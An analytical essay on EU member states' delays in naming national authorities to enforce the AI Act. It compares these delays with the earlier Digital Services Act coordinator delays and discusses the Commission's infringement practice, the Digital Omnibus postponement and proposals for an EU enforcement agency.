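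By March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states, as Marcelin noted, and three of the eight were still awaiting a final national decision. But the list is a poor measure of progress because it had no entry for Denmark, Finland or Hungary, which had already named their authorities by law or decree.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks national implementation of the AI Act, found that nine states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had named nobody. Germany is probably the tenth state to name both, assuming its final law also named a notifying authority, as the draft did. The number may well have risen further by December, since the lower house of Poland's parliament passed a bill on 11 June.

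Appointments under the DSA looked further along at this stage. Ten months after the DSA's deadline, the Commission was pursuing only Belgium and Poland for having no coordinator at all, whereas six states had no AI authority of either kind ten months after the AI Act's deadline. This is partly because the AI Act requires at least two authorities and often involves a dozen. But these six states could have named one quickly and left the rest for later.

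Even a state that names its authorities on time can leave some rules without an enforcer. Denmark's 2025 law naming three market surveillance authorities took effect on the day of the deadline. A year later, the AI Act's transparency rules, which require chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to carry a label, began to apply. Denmark had not decided who would enforce them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A government bill to settle this lapsed with the March 2026 election, and the ministry promised to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. The 2025 law presumably covered only the rules that applied at the time.

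Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, complained that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to object. Under the DSA, the coordinator would automatically have been responsible for any task the state had forgotten to assign. The Future of Life Institute still counts Denmark among its nine states, so at most nine were ready in June.

### Mostly the same states

The states that are now late on the AI Act are largely those the Commission pursued over the DSA. *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation* (Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello) lists the same 13 recipients of DSA letters as the Commission's announcements. The table below, an original calculation, sorts all 27 states by whether they received one of those letters and by their position on the June 2026 tracker.

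| | Both AI authorities named | Partly settled | None named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA letter (13 states) | 1: Cyprus | 8: Czechia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden | 4: Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia |
| No DSA letter (14 states) | 8: Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia | 4: France, Germany, Latvia, Romania | 2: Austria, Greece |

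By June, only one of the 13 states that had received a letter had named both authorities, compared with eight of the 14 that had not. If those nine states were distributed at random among the 27, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Germany's law probably raises the count among states without a letter from eight to nine.

The comparison has weaknesses. Whether the Commission sent a state a letter is an imperfect measure of how late that state was. Germany never received one, although its coordinator only started work partway through 2024. The tracker records whether a state has named its authorities, but not whether they have the powers, penalty rules or staff they need. It also shows only one point in time, and several of the eight partly settled states with a DSA letter could finish naming their authorities within a few months.

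Cyprus is the exception. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would take Cyprus to court over its Digital Services Coordinator, yet Cyprus was among the first nine member states to designate authorities under the AI Act. It gave all the main roles to its Commissioner of Communications, which is about the simplest arrangement the law allows.

The most likely explanation for the pattern is that the same obstacles slow down both laws. Belgium needs agreement among several governments, and Poland's president and cabinet often disagree. These problems remained when the AI Act came along. The table can't show that being late with the DSA made a state late with the AI Act, but it does suggest that a letter from the Commission, whatever it achieved at the time, did not make states more punctual with the next law.

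### The Commission has been slower to act

The European Commission warns on its page about market surveillance authorities that it may open an infringement procedure against a state that fails to name one. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello found no such procedure in data they last updated in March 2026, and there has been no sign of one since. One may still have been opened, because the Commission's monthly announcements cover only its main decisions, and a letter opening a procedure could appear in its infringement register without much publicity.

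The first DSA letters went out 67 days after the deadline. By 5 December 2026 the AI Act's deadline had passed 490 days earlier.

This looks less lenient beside the Commission's handling of the EU's deforestation law, which required states to name authorities by 30 December 2023 to check that goods sold in the EU have not contributed to deforestation. The Commission opened procedures against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland almost three years after that deadline, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria's failure was fairly small, since it had named authorities for every product except rubber.

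Three laws are too few to show what is normal, but the DSA may be the unusual one. Its rules already applied in full when the member states missed their deadline. EU legislators have postponed the main duties under both the deforestation law and the AI Act, so appointing an authority is less urgent. If that is why the Commission is waiting, it may not send letters about the AI Act until the high-risk rules are close to applying.

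In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland asked for more consideration of a German suggestion either to extend the deadline for setting up national supervision or to have a "standstill period" before the Commission starts any infringement procedure. The recitals of the final law contain new dates for the high-risk rules but none for naming authorities. The Commission does not seem to have acted, however, so Germany may have got the standstill in practice.

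### Who compares the two laws

Explicit comparisons with the coordinators are rare. The clearest is by Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, who describe market surveillance authorities as "an equivalent to the Digital Services Coordinators". In a footnote, they also list the DSA procedures and remark that the Commission had opened none under the AI Act, despite the missing authorities.

Their main argument is about what national laws prioritise rather than how late they were. They tracked how all 27 states had implemented four digital laws and found that national DSA legislation went into most detail on punishment. It said much less about newer tasks, such as certifying trusted flaggers or giving researchers access to data. They see early signs of the same preference under the AI Act, where market surveillance authorities are getting most of the attention and the arrangements for monitoring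 systems after sale or involving civil society are largely undeveloped. This is plausible, but the amount of legal text is a weak guide to priorities, because fines need detailed rules on procedure and appeals that meetings with civil society groups don't.

*The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* (De Gregorio and Demková, 2025) also discusses the DSA and the AI Act together. It warns that the AI Act's more decentralised model could create "a patchwork of enforcement practices" and leave people with uneven protection. Its concern about the DSA is that the Commission's powers over the largest platforms may sideline national authorities. This is nearly the opposite of the problem of late or powerless coordinators, which is not part of the paper's argument.

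Other warnings are more general. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), from 31 civil society organisations, said that the rights in the AI Act would remain "hollow promises" unless the Commission and member states acted quickly. It asked the Commission to use its oversight powers but did not mention the coordinators. Schrepel's *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do.

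Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, argue that most member states lack the expertise to supervise the AI Act. Much of their evidence on national authorities comes from data protection. In 2024 the German data protection authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, while a dozen states issued fewer than ten each. Country size explains some of that gap. Zenner and Koomen also cite privacy campaigner Max Schrems's figure that Ireland's data protection authority dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision.

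The lesson from data protection applies only partly to the AI Act. Ireland matters so much in data protection because it leads the cases against most of the big American platforms, and the AI Act gives no country that role. Differences in national effort are more relevant, because the AI Act depends on each state to police its own market.

### How well the comparison holds

The AI Act's territorial rules limit the damage that one missing authority can do, but they also mean that far more states need a working authority. Although a delay in Bulgaria matters little to France under either law, under the AI Act Bulgarians can't rely on other countries' authorities to make up for it.

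Splitting the work among several authorities also has mixed effects. Ireland named 15 existing bodies and the Netherlands plans to use ten. Negotiating who does what takes time, and as Denmark found, a task can end up with no authority responsible for it. But these bodies already have inspectors, offices and powers under other laws, so even a state that hasn't named its AI authorities has existing resources to draw on. The coordinators were often existing regulators too, though, and many still lacked the particular powers they needed.

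The biggest difference is the timetable. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, national authorities mainly have to enforce the bans on certain AI practices and the transparency rules, which is less than the coordinators had to enforce from their first day. The Omnibus did, however, add bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

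The recitals list the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as one reason for the postponement, alongside late technical standards. States that were late in setting up their authorities therefore helped to delay the rules those authorities were supposed to enforce. This is a worse result than anything the late coordinators caused, because the DSA still applied on schedule, even in Poland.

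The postponement may also leave authorities with fewer systems to check when the rules take effect. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. Every CV-ranking tool that goes on sale before December 2027 could benefit. The exemption will matter less if companies redesign their products often, as AI companies do.

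States also have less spare time than the new dates suggest. A notified body must assess some products before they are sold, and a notifying authority has to approve that body first. The Omnibus allows bodies already approved under product laws to assess AI systems for 18 months, on certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the product rules apply. A state that names its notifying authority in mid-2028 would probably leave its own assessors unable to take on new work.

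The AI Office's larger role under the Omnibus protects against missing national authorities in some of the most important cases, but it shifts the capacity problem to Brussels. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained the power to demand access to advanced models in August 2026. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A state that has not named a single point of contact also lacks the normal route for asking the AI Office to act.

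### What could be done about it

The easiest remedy is for the Commission to send letters now. Up to five of the 13 states in the DSA cases seem to have complied after a letter alone, and governments can often name an authority without a new law, as Poland's cabinet did by resolution. The six states that had named no authority by June would be the natural place to start.

Legal action is much less effective against a government that can't get a bill through parliament, and a fine would take years. The Commission may also be reluctant to act. The European Parliament (2026) observed in a resolution that the Commission seems to prefer dialogue to taking states to court. Zenner and Koomen suggest that it hesitates for fear of upsetting the governments whose votes it needs for new laws. A letter would still take little effort, and the Commission could send it while continuing to talk.

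Germany's idea of a longer deadline has some logic for the high-risk rules, since it makes little sense to sue a state for lacking inspectors to enforce rules that don't yet apply. But the bans and transparency rules already apply, so it would be better to give states until 2027 to get ready to enforce the high-risk rules and no extra time for the rest.

Others would change the institutions. The first of three steps Zenner and Koomen propose is a forum, modelled on a British one, in which the EU's digital regulators would share information and agree on guidance. They think it could start in 2027 but admit that it could not close the gap alone because it would have no binding powers. It also could not replace an authority that a state had failed to name. A group of Commission officials has suggested obliging every state to create a digital ministry, which would add another obligation for states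 that are already late.

The second step is to convert an existing EU agency that manages health and digital funding into a Digital Enforcement Agency with 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission's planned enforcement teams. The agency would investigate and fine the largest companies, and a fixed budget and fees from those companies would protect it from political pressure. The third step, which is further off, is to change the EU treaties to create fully independent enforcement agencies.

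The agency faces serious legal and political objections. Since its *Meroni* ruling of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU agencies may have. Zenner and Koomen reply that the Court has since allowed agencies to use discretion within precise limits, and that the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority works on that basis. Ireland and Germany have resisted giving up national powers, and the Commission would lose some of its own. Governments would also have to fund the agency.

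A more basic objection is that the agency is designed to address political interference and weak enforcement against the biggest companies. These are real problems, but they have little to do with late designation. The agency would start with 20 to 24 companies, all large platforms or developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities would keep domestic cases. It might take over a cross-border dispute about a hiring tool. But if a local firm sold such a tool only in Croatia, the case would still fall to the Croatian authority, and Croatia had no such authority in June 2026.

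A dedicated EU agency would also come late. According to Zenner and Koomen, the AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2029 whether enforcement needs one. By then the rules on hiring software will have applied for 20 months.
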